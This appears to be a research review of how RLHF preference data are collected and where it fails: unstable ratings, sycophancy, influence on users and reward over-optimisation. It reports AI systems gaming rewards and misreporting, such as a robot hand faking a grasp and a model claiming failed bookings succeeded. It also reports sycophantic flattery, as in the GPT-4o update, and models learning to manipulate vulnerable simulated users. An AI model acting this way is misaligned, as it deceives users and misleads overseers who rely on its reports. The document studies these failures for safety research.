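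Some survey answers may not reflect any preference. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that, on several political issues, people's answers to the same question at different times were only weakly correlated. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe this as evidence of "non-attitudes", answers that people give to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant. They add that the distribution of answers changes dramatically when a survey offers "I don't know" as an option.

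None of this means that people lack stable preferences in general. *The Synthesis of Preference*, a paper on consumer research, argues that psychologists may have overemphasised how far preferences are constructed, and that lasting dispositions are common and important. Ghafouri and colleagues also accept that many judgements in RLHF are sound, particularly when one answer is clearly better.

### Safeguards in elicitation

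If the question helps create the preference, the person asking is partly responsible for the result. In *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999) compared eliciting preferences to architecture and called for a "building code" to prevent faults in the process. They said the rules should depend on the purpose of the measurement.

Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiment with real money used three safeguards: repeating questions, asking in more than one format and discussing contradictions with the respondent. They interviewed the 11 students who had contradicted themselves. Six changed at least one answer after a little persuasion. Three changed only after the experimenter showed them how their answers could lose them points. The student above, for example, would buy the long shot for 550 points, swap it for the safe bet he preferred and sell that for 400, losing 150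 points without playing either bet. The experimenter could then repeat the trades. The other two refused to change anything.

This kind of interview can also create a preference. The experimenter became more directive when students resisted, so some may have changed their answers to please her or end the conversation. Even so, the interview gave them a chance to decide which answer they stood by.

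An easier safeguard is to measure unreliability and correct for it. In *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, King (2025) covers surveys in which people choose between options described by several attributes. He reports large measurement error across more than 13 such surveys and recommends adding one question to estimate it.

Ordinary annotation has few of these checks. Ghafouri and colleagues note that in widely used RLHF datasets, the same person rarely rates the same output twice. InstructGPT's contractor screening could not show whether someone would give the same answer a week later. None of the published recipes discussed so far reports asking labellers to resolve their own contradictions, so these safeguards count as dropped.

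Cost doesn't fully explain why these checks are missing. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5 per cent of items would add $250 to a $5,000 project. They recommend putting at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat, so that people don't just remember their answer. Testing alternative wordings costs more, and a full study with interviews and repeats after a week or two would increase the budget by at least half.

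### Inconsistent ratings in two datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues divide annotators' responses into four types, each of which calls for a different remedy.

| Type | What the response reflects | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference; the task required an answer | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | Whatever stood out at the time | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
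| Measurement artefact | A misread answer or misunderstood scale | Fix the form or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | The person's values or tastes, even if not fully settled | Use it for training |

They looked for these types in two datasets of ratings on 100-point scales. In PRISM, people rated chatbot replies during conversations. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 requests to a chatbot. Neither dataset consists of the pairwise choices that standard reward models learn from.

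In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which the same person rated identical replies from the same model to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. One person rated a chatbot's polite response to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers classified 25 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. In one of the constructed preferences, a person gave ratings of 87 and 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. A reader could see that reply as either balanced or evasive.

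These figures cover only the contradictions, so they don't show how common non-attitudes are among all ratings. The classification also depended on whether the researchers could imagine someone having a preference about the content. They found this implausible for greetings, which largely explains why they classified all 18 contradictions on greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes. The matching criteria did not include the rest of the conversation, so some people may have had good reasons to score the same reply differently.

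The overall rate of inconsistency in PRISM is also unclear. The main results report inconsistency in 20 per cent of similar pairs, but an appendix using the same similarity threshold reports 55 per cent. For PluriHarms, both report 36 per cent.

PluriHarms has no exact repeats, so the researchers used it to test the effect of framing. They identified three pairs of differently worded requests that they considered equivalent. A person's two ratings for a pair were within 15 points 71 per cent of the time and more than 30 points apart 17 per cent of the time. One person rated a request for instructions on overriding a nuclear reactor's controls 100 and a reworded version 0.

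The average ratings show when such inconsistency matters:

| Pair of requests | Average ratings | People whose ratings differed by more than 30 |
|---|---|---|
| College education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5% |
| Finding security flaws in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24% |

Individuals were about as inconsistent on the app as on the reactor. Their differences on the app almost cancelled out, so the wording would hardly affect a reward model trained on many people's ratings. On the reactor, the differences mostly went in the same direction, so a gap of 15 points remained after averaging.

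In four other pairs, one request was meant to be clearly more harmful, and people rated it at least 15 points lower than the milder one about 8 per cent of the time. A single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent and which request was more harmful in the other four. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge this and the small number of pairs as limitations. They also say that an apparent non-attitude could reflect unusual values.

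### Removing inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues then filtered inconsistent annotators out of PluriHarms. They report that this flipped the majority judgement of harm for 18.6 per cent of prompts and moved average ratings by over 13 points.

Their appendix supports smaller effects. The 13 points are the difference between the more consistent half of the annotators and the less consistent half, so removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points. Panels drawn from the more consistent half reached a different majority verdict from panels drawn from everyone on 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11 per cent, and panels from the less consistent half did so on 11 prompts. The 18.6 per cent seems to be the sum of the two, although a developer who filtered annotators would make only one of these changes.

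The panels had only five members, and Li and colleagues deliberately filled the dataset with borderline requests. Verdicts flip more easily under those conditions than they would on a typical set of prompts.

The measure of inconsistency is also open to question. For each person, Ghafouri and colleagues divided the variance of the ratings within a theme, such as privacy, by the variance expected in random sets of that person's ratings. If the ratio is near 1, knowing the theme does little to help predict how the person will rate a request. The researchers interpret this as a sign of weak or absent preferences. But someone who judges requests by their details instead of their theme could also have a ratio near 1, even if they would give exactly the same ratings next week.

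Annotators who were more consistent by this measure rated requests as more harmful. Removing the less consistent annotators would therefore make the training data stricter as well as less noisy, and some of those excluded may simply hold more permissive views. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic and psychological traits did little to predict inconsistency, so developers could not screen for it in advance. They leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

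### Weak preferences and coin tosses

A defender of RLHF can reply that a random utility model predicts inconsistent choices. If someone picks answer A over answer B 75 per cent of the time, the Bradley-Terry model gives A a lead of log 3, or 1.1 points, which reasonably describes a weak preference. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that this reading is often right and that training on such choices can be defensible, but they object that a 75–25 split can also arise in other ways.

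Suppose half the labellers always prefer A and the other half have no preference and toss a coin. A wins 75 per cent of the time, as it would if every labeller had the same weak preference and chose A 75 per cent of the time. Asking everyone the question twice would distinguish the two groups, because labellers in the mixed group would repeat their answer 75 per cent of the time on average, compared with 62.5 per cent for those with the weak preference.

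The random answers, like ties settled by coin toss, shrink A's lead but leave it ahead. A systematic effect is worse because it can create a lead where labellers have no preference. If they pick the first answer 75 per cent of the time, and A always comes first, the model gives A a lead of 1.1 points. Randomising the order removes this error, but developers can't remove every effect of wording or format this way.

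### Ratings and comparisons

Developers sometimes turn separate ratings into pairs by treating the higher-rated answer as the preferred one. This assumes that people would have picked the same winner in a direct comparison.

Slovic's review describes an experiment in which people considered two road-safety programmes, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When asked to choose, 67 per cent picked that programme. Other participants filled in a missing figure to make the two programmes equally attractive, and their answers implied that only 4 per cent would have picked it. Slovic and colleagues proposed that people give the most important attribute more weight when they choose than when they have to give a number, such as a rating. By that reasoning, labellers might give accuracy more weight when they compare two answers than when they rate each one separately.

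Hritik Bansal, John Dang and Aditya Grover tested ratings and direct comparisons on language-model answers in 2023. The preferences implied by the ratings disagreed with the comparisons about 60 per cent of the time, for both human and AI annotators. Some disagreement is unavoidable, because two answers can receive equal ratings while a comparison usually produces a winner. But the result is a strong reason not to treat the two formats as interchangeable.

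### Labellers under strain

A labeller's state of mind may also affect the answer. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that people who work for long periods under stressful or distressing conditions may start to reward different qualities. They model this by letting the reward depend on the labeller's state s:

P(y beats y′ in state s) = σ( r(x,y|s) − r(x,y′|s) )

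The reward model learns from the average of these probabilities across the states labellers were in. Suppose rested labellers prefer a direct answer to a soothing one 73 per cent of the time, and strained labellers prefer the soothing one just as often. If strained labellers supply a fifth of the labels, the direct answer wins 64 per cent of comparisons and its reward lead falls from 1 point to 0.57, and if they supply half, the lead disappears.

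Collecting more labels under the same conditions would make the result more precise without correcting the shift, and labellers under the same strain might still agree with one another.

So far this is a hypothesis with a plan for testing it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have not measured the effect in preference data, and they note that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling. People who label harmful material may also compare chatbot answers for the same contractor, but it isn't known how much the labelling affects their comparisons.

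### Unstable labels and biased labels

The earlier researchers warned that answers would vary with the wording, format and timing of the question. Evidence from PRISM and PluriHarms supports that warning for individual ratings, but it doesn't show how much the variation harms a trained chatbot.

A preference for answers that agree with the user is a different problem because it can be stable. Someone who likes to hear that they are right may choose the agreeable answer every time, however the developer words the question. This labeller would look reliable on repeated items, and the response could count as a genuine preference under Ghafouri and colleagues' tests. With the old safeguards, developers would probably have collected more consistent labels, but those labels could still have rewarded agreement.

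## Sycophancy and influence on the user

Two processes could lead a chatbot to tell people what they want to hear. In the first, labellers prefer answers that agree with the user, the reward model learns that preference, and training makes the chatbot sycophantic, meaning that it tends to endorse or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. In the second, the chatbot earns more reward by changing what the user wants. For example, a chatbot that is bad at arithmetic but good at encouragement would get better ratings from a user who came to care less about arithmetic. A training method that counts later ratings could therefore favour conversations that make the user care less about it.

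### Early warnings

Ajeya Cotra suggested in 2021 that training on human judgements would produce answers that appeal to the judges but are flawed, according to *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023). This warning identified the cause but covered any answer that looks better than it is, not only sycophantic ones. Ethan Perez and colleagues were more specific in 2022, finding that language models tended to give answers that matched users' stated views. They suspected that flaws in human preferences were responsible.

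Warnings about influence came largely from research on recommender systems, which choose the videos or posts a person sees next. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) cites Stuart Russell's 2019 argument that a system trained to satisfy people's future preferences will try to make those preferences easier to satisfy. In 2020 David Krueger and colleagues argued for keeping systems myopic, so that they ignore rewards after the current step. These researchers were specific about the incentive and the role of looking ahead, but their warnings, as Carroll and colleagues present them, include no estimate of how far a system would shift anyone's views.

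### Agreement in the preference data

Sharma and colleagues tested five assistants for sycophancy, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The assistants praised a poem or an argument more when the user claimed to like it. When a user challenged an answer with "Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of questions. Llama 2's accuracy fell by up to 27 per cent when the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer.

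To find out whether labellers had encouraged sycophancy, the researchers had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's early helpfulness data in terms of 23 features, such as truthfulness. They then used logistic regression to predict the labellers' choices from these features. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer labellers preferred. But labellers also tended to prefer truthful answers, and no single feature changed the probability of an answer being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Optimising answers against the reward model for Claude 2 increased some forms of sycophancy and reduced others.

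### How training amplifies a small preference

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when a preference of this kind changes a model's behaviour. Let A be 1 if an answer endorses the user's mistaken belief and 0 if it does not. Under the exact solution to the RLHF objective, training changes the share of endorsing answers by

Cov₀( A, exp(r/β) ) / Z

where Cov₀ is the covariance over the starting model's answers. A covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. The formula follows in two steps. After training, the average of A is the starting model's average of A·exp(r/β), divided by Z, and Z is the starting model's average of exp(r/β). Subtracting the original average of A leaves the covariance divided by Z.

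When β is large, the change is approximately Cov₀(A, r)/β, so its direction depends only on whether endorsing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones.

Suppose half of the starting model's answers agree with the user, and agreement earns 0.2 more reward. With β = 0.5, training multiplies the odds of an agreeing answer by exp(0.4), or 1.49. The agreeing share rises from 50 per cent to 1.49/2.49, or about 60 per cent. The approximation gives the same result, since the covariance between agreement and reward is 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05, and dividing by 0.5 gives a rise of 10 percentage points. With β = 0.1, the share reaches 88 per cent. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward gap of 0.2 means that labellers prefer the agreeing answer only 55 per cent of the time, so a slight preference among labellers can greatly increase how often the model agrees.

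The effect also depends on the starting model. If 1 per cent of its answers agreed with the user, the same gap with β = 0.5 would raise the share to just 1.5 per cent. A model that reliably corrects a particular error before training can therefore drift only slightly towards agreeing with it.

When β is small, training can make agreeing answers more common even if their average reward is lower than that of correcting answers. Suppose every correcting answer scores 1, while nine in ten agreeing answers score 0 and the tenth, which is unusually charming, scores 3. Agreeing answers then average only 0.3. With β = 10, training reduces their share of all answers from 50 to 48 per cent. With β = 0.5, their share rises from 50 to 85 per cent, because training favours the few answers with very high scores.

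Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of any answer that endorses a mistaken belief:

λ = β · log( m₁/m₀ )

Here m₁ is the starting model's average of exp(r/β) over endorsing answers, and m₀ is the same average over correcting ones. If the formula gives a negative number, the penalty is zero. In the example with a gap of 0.2, the penalty is also 0.2, which keeps the agreeing share at 50 per cent. The researchers prove that this penalty prevents any increase in endorsement while changing the ordinary RLHF result as little as possible, measured by KL divergence.

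The penalty leaves in place any sycophancy the starting model had. It also requires a program that detects when a user is wrong and when an answer endorses the error, and training could exploit that program's mistakes. Shapira and colleagues did not test the penalty, but they cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy.

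One experiment tested whether reward models favour agreement, using factual questions on which a user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. For each question, a model wrote 64 answers that endorsed the user's error and 64 that corrected it, and public reward models scored them. The endorsing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of questions. Picking the highest-scoring answer from a larger set made endorsement more common on those questions and, as the theory predicts, less common on the rest. The reward models therefore favoured correction on most questions, but the overall effect of training depends on which questions people ask.

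### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, as well as changes involving memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

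The results of OpenAI's automated tests were generally good, and users in a small trial liked the new version. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the release checks did not test specifically for sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because of the positive trial. That trial was poorly suited to detecting sycophancy because its measures included the same kind of thumbs ratings that training now rewarded.

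The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April, and OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release checks and to let behavioural problems block a launch even when user trials look good, and it planned to try some updates on volunteers first. A few days before announcing these changes, OpenAI said in a shorter post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

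The episode fits Shapira and colleagues' account of how a preference for agreement spreads through training. But OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment separating the effect of the thumbs ratings from the effects of the other changes.

### Measurements in 2026

Agreeing with a user is a fault only when the user is wrong or needs to hear a qualification. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore used a language model to judge both the user's claim and the response. In one check, the model's verdicts matched those of most human raters on 92 per cent of 299 examples. The paper then examined three collections of human preferences: Anthropic's early data, votes from Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, for which people in five countries compared answers.

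The first three columns of figures show how often the preferred answer was more, equally or less agreeable than the alternative. The last column shows the percentage-point difference between "more" and "less" when the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim.

| Dataset | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Difference on invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's early data | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +3.4 |
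| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | −2.3 |

Excluding ties, people preferred the more agreeable answer about 59 per cent of the time in the first two datasets and 52 per cent in the third. Some of that preference is harmless, because it also appears when the user's claim is correct. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that labellers generally like flattery. This is a fair description of labellers, but preference data may still contribute to sycophancy. Training can turn a 55 per cent preference into a much larger change, as the example above shows, and people in Chatbot Arena strongly preferred agreement on a type of claim where agreement does harm.

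Shapira and colleagues suggest that datasets may differ partly because people who label answers to their own prompts may share a mistake in the prompt and so prefer an answer that repeats it. Chatbot Arena's voters do judge answers to their own prompts, but the three datasets also differ in participants, topics and instructions, so comparing them cannot test this conjecture.

Replacing human labellers with AI judges may not prevent sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected 20 values, such as empathy and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers. They trained a small Llama model with rubrics that emphasised these values and with rubrics that played them down. Emphasising the values produced 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than playing them down. Rubrics based on randomly chosen values increased such agreement in some cases and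 reduced it in others, so the risk depends on the rubric's content.

The researchers found a larger effect after training, when the chatbot receives information about the user. Across 14 models, placing a matching user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points. An earlier conversation also raised it, even one from a different person, whereas a long analytical text slightly lowered it. OpenAI had also found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases. Better preference data would therefore address only part of the problem.

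### Gaining by changing the user

Carroll and colleagues model a person's reactions as a reward function that can change. Let R(a; θ) be the reward that a person in state θ gives to action a, where the state includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. A recommender system that maximises clicks over time is in effect maximising

R(a₁; θ₁) + R(a₂; θ₂) + R(a₃; θ₃) + …

Each action counts as the person judges it at the time, but earlier actions can affect later states.

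In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He dislikes them at first, so the first one earns a reward of −100. It also turns him into a believer, so each later one earns +100. The total is zero after two steps and +100 after three, which is more than leaving him alone would earn. A system that plans three or more steps ahead will therefore convert Bob, although he would have objected at the start.

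Planning only one step ahead would protect Bob, but some harmful incentives would remain. Clickbait earns clicks immediately and loses trust later, so only a system that plans further ahead accounts for that loss. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer planning horizons partly to avoid clickbait. OpenAI's promise to weight long-term satisfaction involves a similar trade-off. It should discourage flattery that users come to regret, but it could also reward a chatbot for changing what satisfies them.

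Another option is for the system to judge everything by the person's original preferences. If Bob already believed in conspiracy theories when the system learned his preferences, it would keep him believing in them, even if he later began to change his mind. This approach could also make someone miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life if he had it. A system that followed his original ambition would push him to become a poet and remain one.

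Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives and found that each either allowed undesirable influence or was too cautious. The strictest objective permits a course of action only if every version of the person would prefer it to the system doing nothing, so in Bob's case the system can only do nothing.

Sycophancy might be understood as a form of influence, because labellers judge an answer after reading it, and flattery, an authoritative tone or missing information can sway their judgement. But standard RLHF scores each answer separately, so the chatbot cannot increase its reward on later prompts by changing a labeller's preferences, which largely removes the incentive to change them.

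### Training on simulated approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when developers train on users' approval directly. They used language models to simulate the users and trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on their positive and negative ratings with KTO. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in four settings:

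- **Therapy:** the model encouraged users who wanted support for violence, theft or drug use.
- **Politics:** it agreed strongly with users' opinions, however extreme.
- **Travel booking:** when the booking tool failed, it told users that the booking had succeeded or discouraged them from making the trip.
- **Advice:** when users were unsure about trying something harmful, such as smoking, it left out the drawbacks.

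The therapy and politics results are extreme sycophancy, since the users already held the views the model endorsed. Claiming that a failed booking succeeded is deception. The model gained from changing what users wanted or did in only two cases, when it talked them out of a trip and when it talked them into a harmful choice. In the advice setting, the researchers designed the simulated users to enjoy the harmful choice and give higher ratings afterwards, which they acknowledge is unrealistic.

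Williams and colleagues also made only some therapy users responsive to harmful encouragement. Even when these were 2 per cent of users, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and treated the others appropriately. Suppose 98 per cent of users give +1 for good advice and −1 for encouragement, and the other 2 per cent do the reverse. Giving everyone good advice averages 0.96, and encouraging everyone averages −0.96. Encouraging only the 2 per cent and giving the rest good advice averages 1, so training favours telling the two groups apart. Paid labellers are harder to target in this way because the model usually knows nothing about them.

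Standard tests often missed the harmful behaviour. When only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored about the same as the original on tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Adding safety data improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when it made up three quarters of the training set. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking setting, this stopped the model from lying that bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead.

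These experiments show that training on approval can produce manipulation if some users reward it, but not how many real users would. The conversations had only one or two turns, because training over as many as ten turns was too unstable to produce noticeably more harm. The experiments therefore could not test for slow changes in a person's preferences, the main concern about recommender systems.

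### Covert and open persuasion

A chatbot can gain from changing people's preferences only if it can change them. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this on 3,160 people. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second group used an unmodified chatbot. A third group also used an unmodified chatbot, then had one conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade them.

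Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. Other work makes the larger figure plausible. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than championship debaters and professional canvassers, mainly because they could quickly supply more information.

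The small covert effect is evidence that everyday chatbot use will not steadily reshape people's politics. It also suggests that training would not easily produce this kind of influence, because a one-point shift over eight weeks would barely change anyone's ratings. But the researchers instructed their chatbot to oppose the user's view. A chatbot trained on approval would be more likely to reinforce what the user already believes, which the experiment did not test.

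People's approval is also a poor safeguard against harmful persuasion. In experiments reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot that argued either for or against it. Those who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the chatbot as more informative and collaborative, and reported more trust in AI. Training a model on such ratings would have rewarded the misleading conversations. But instructing the chatbot to give only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to promote conspiracies, and later corrections reversed the effect of the misleading conversations.

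### Which warning came true

Cotra and Perez et al. warned about sycophancy. Labellers sometimes reward agreement, reward models learn to do the same, and further training can amplify the effect. The early warnings were right about this route but incomplete, because AI judges and information about the user can also increase sycophancy.

The warning about recommender systems concerns a separate problem from sycophancy. A chatbot can flatter users without any incentive to change them, and standard RLHF creates little such incentive. Williams and colleagues produced behaviour closer to that warning in simulation, but neither their experiments nor the GPT-4o episode shows that a deployed chatbot has learned to make its users easier to please.

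Sycophancy and influence on the user could merge into one problem if developers repeatedly train a chatbot on ratings from returning users whom it remembers. If the chatbot's agreement strengthened a user's belief, the user would be more likely to approve of agreement later. Developers could check for this by randomly assigning users to a chatbot trained on their ratings or to one trained without them, then comparing how the two groups' beliefs change over several months. Unlike the covert-persuasion experiment, in which the model was instructed to persuade, this would test influence that arises from training.

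## Optimising against a learned reward

Agreement with the user is only one of the shortcuts a reward model may score too highly. A reward model can predict people's choices well on ordinary answers and still fail once a language model trains to maximise its score, because training favours whatever the reward model overrates. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, described the problem in monetary policy in 1975.

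Reinforcement learning researchers found early on that a program could earn reward without doing the intended task. In a boat-racing game, where a hand-written reward gave points for hitting targets along the course, a program learned to circle through the same few targets instead of finishing the race. Learning the reward from human judgements was supposed to avoid such mistakes, but programs could exploit a learned reward too. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was meant to grasp an object but instead put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth.

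The robot hand's failure and the endless Pong rallies from the same project had different causes. In Pong, the reward predictor did not match the judges' preferences, and comparisons collected during training corrected it. With the robot hand, the judges themselves were mistaken, so more comparisons from the same camera angle would have reinforced the error.

### Why search finds the errors

Suppose half of a model's answers are correct. The reward model's scores are normally distributed, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 for correct answers, and a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 for wrong ones. Given one answer of each kind, the reward model scores the correct one higher 67 per cent of the time, which is a typical accuracy. Picking the higher-scoring of two random answers raises the share of correct ones from 50 to 59 per cent. But the highest-scoring of 1,000 answers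 is correct less than 1 per cent of the time, because wrong answers' scores vary more and nearly all the highest scores therefore belong to wrong answers.

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) examined this on problems with checkable solutions, using 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and model. How often the reward model picked a correct answer depended heavily on the extreme scores, which an ordinary accuracy test hardly measures. The chance that a set of answers included a correct one did not explain how often the reward model succeeded.

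### The over-optimisation curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true quality changes as optimisation continues. Human labels would have cost too much, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They labelled 100,000 comparisons with it, trained smaller reward models on most of them, and optimised a language model against the smaller models. They then checked the results with the gold model.

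One of their methods was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. This moves the output away from the starting model by a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed the curve

true reward = d·(a − c·d)

where a sets how fast quality improves at first and c how soon over-optimisation cancels the gain. With a = 1 and c = 0.1, true reward peaks at 2.5 when d = 5 and is back at the starting model's level when d = 10. Reaching d = 5 would take about 200 billion answers per prompt, far more than the 60,000 in the largest test. With c = 0.25, the peak comes at d = 2, or about 150 answers. Larger reward models had a smaller c, so developers could optimise against them for longer.

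For reinforcement learning, the best-fitting curve was d·(a − c·log d). Reinforcement learning also needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so the amount of optimisation at a given KL divergence can differ greatly between the two methods.

Gao and colleagues explain the curve using a classification of Goodhart effects by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. Any high score is partly luck. If the reward model's errors are random and vary as much as true quality does, an answer that scores 4 points above average can be expected to be only 2 points better. Such errors make the gain smaller than the score suggests, but they can't make quality fall if they are normally distributed and independent of quality. In the example with 1,000 answers, they weren't independent, because the errors were larger for wrong answers. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to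 answers unlike any in the training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

Their curve shows only the gap between the reward model and the labels, so it would not capture the robot hand case, in which the labels themselves were wrong.

### Findings since 2022

Over-optimisation also occurs in training without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in quality, as judged by GPT-4, in DPO and similar methods. The 2022 formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

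Gao and colleagues found that more preference data helped, but not by a clear formula. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K the KL divergence that the developer allows, the achievable gain is roughly proportional to

√( min( log M, K ) )

The best of N random draws from a normal distribution exceeds the average by at most √(2·log N) standard deviations. A set of M comparisons covers at most 2M answers, so it cannot support a larger gain than picking the best of 2M. Limiting the KL divergence from the starting model to K similarly caps the gain at √(2K) standard deviations. Once K reaches about log M, moving further from the starting model adds no achievable gain and risks over-optimisation.

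More data therefore raises the ceiling very slowly. Ignoring constants, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million raises it by only 41 per cent. The theory assumes that the quality of each answer is independent of the others, whereas a real reward model that learns about one answer also learns about similar ones. The formula still explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, although these again used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people.

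*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) extends the work to judges that write text. Larger judges and larger language models were both associated with higher peak scores. The paper does not present this as a universal law, because it covers only 16 configurations and the gold evaluator was also used to choose which versions to count.

### Keeping the system uncertain

Before RLHF reached language models, some researchers proposed a different remedy. If nobody can write down or learn the reward exactly, the system should remain uncertain about it and act accordingly. In 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, also called an assistance game, in which a person and a robot both try to maximise the person's reward but only the person knows what it is.

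Uncertainty gives the robot a reason to ask before acting. Suppose an action has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 4 to the person and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −5. Acting without asking is worth 0.4 on average, while asking first and acting only with permission is worth 2.4. A robot that replaced these possibilities with its best estimate of 0.4 would have no reason to ask.

Inverse Reward Design (2017) applies the idea to rewards that people write by hand. It treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the situations she had in mind. If she designed a robot's reward for terrain with grass and dirt, that reward is little evidence of how she wants the robot to treat lava. A robot using this method considers many rewards that fit the designer's choice, including some under which lava is disastrous, so it goes round the lava if it also plans cautiously.

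Both proposals require the true reward to be among the possibilities the system considers. A system cautious enough to avoid everything unfamiliar will reject good new answers along with bad ones. Keeping track of possible rewards is also much easier for a few types of terrain than for every text a chatbot could write.

Christiano and colleagues described their 2017 method as a special case of cooperative IRL in which the person can only state preferences. But the method used uncertainty about the reward only to choose which clips to show people. For training, it averaged the scores from its three reward predictors and maximised that average. Suppose the predictors score an ordinary answer 2, 2 and 2, and a strange one 6, 5 and −4. Training would favour the strange answer because its average is higher, at 2.3. A more cautious method, scoring each answer by its lowest prediction, would favour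 the ordinary one.

### The KL penalty and fresh data

Standard RLHF treats the score of a single reward model as exact. The KL penalty partly compensates by keeping the language model close to the kind of answers that the reward model scored accurately. Aouad and colleagues call a limit on KL divergence the consensus recipe against over-optimisation, although many developers of reasoning models have dropped the penalty.

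The KL penalty is a crude substitute for uncertainty because it penalises every departure from the starting model, including improvements. In the 2022 experiments, it had about the same effect as stopping training early. At any given KL divergence, true reward was no higher with the penalty than without it. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. They also point out that a small, targeted change can greatly alter a model's behaviour while adding little KL divergence.

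Collecting fresh comparisons addresses the cause more directly, because the reward model is retrained on the answers that the language model now writes. Under the reinforcement learning curve, splitting training into k rounds with a new reward model for each adds c·d·log k to the true reward. With a = 1, c = 0.3 and d = 10, the true reward is 3.1 with one round and 7.3 with four. The calculation assumes that a and c stay the same in every round, that the distances add up, and that the labels are right.

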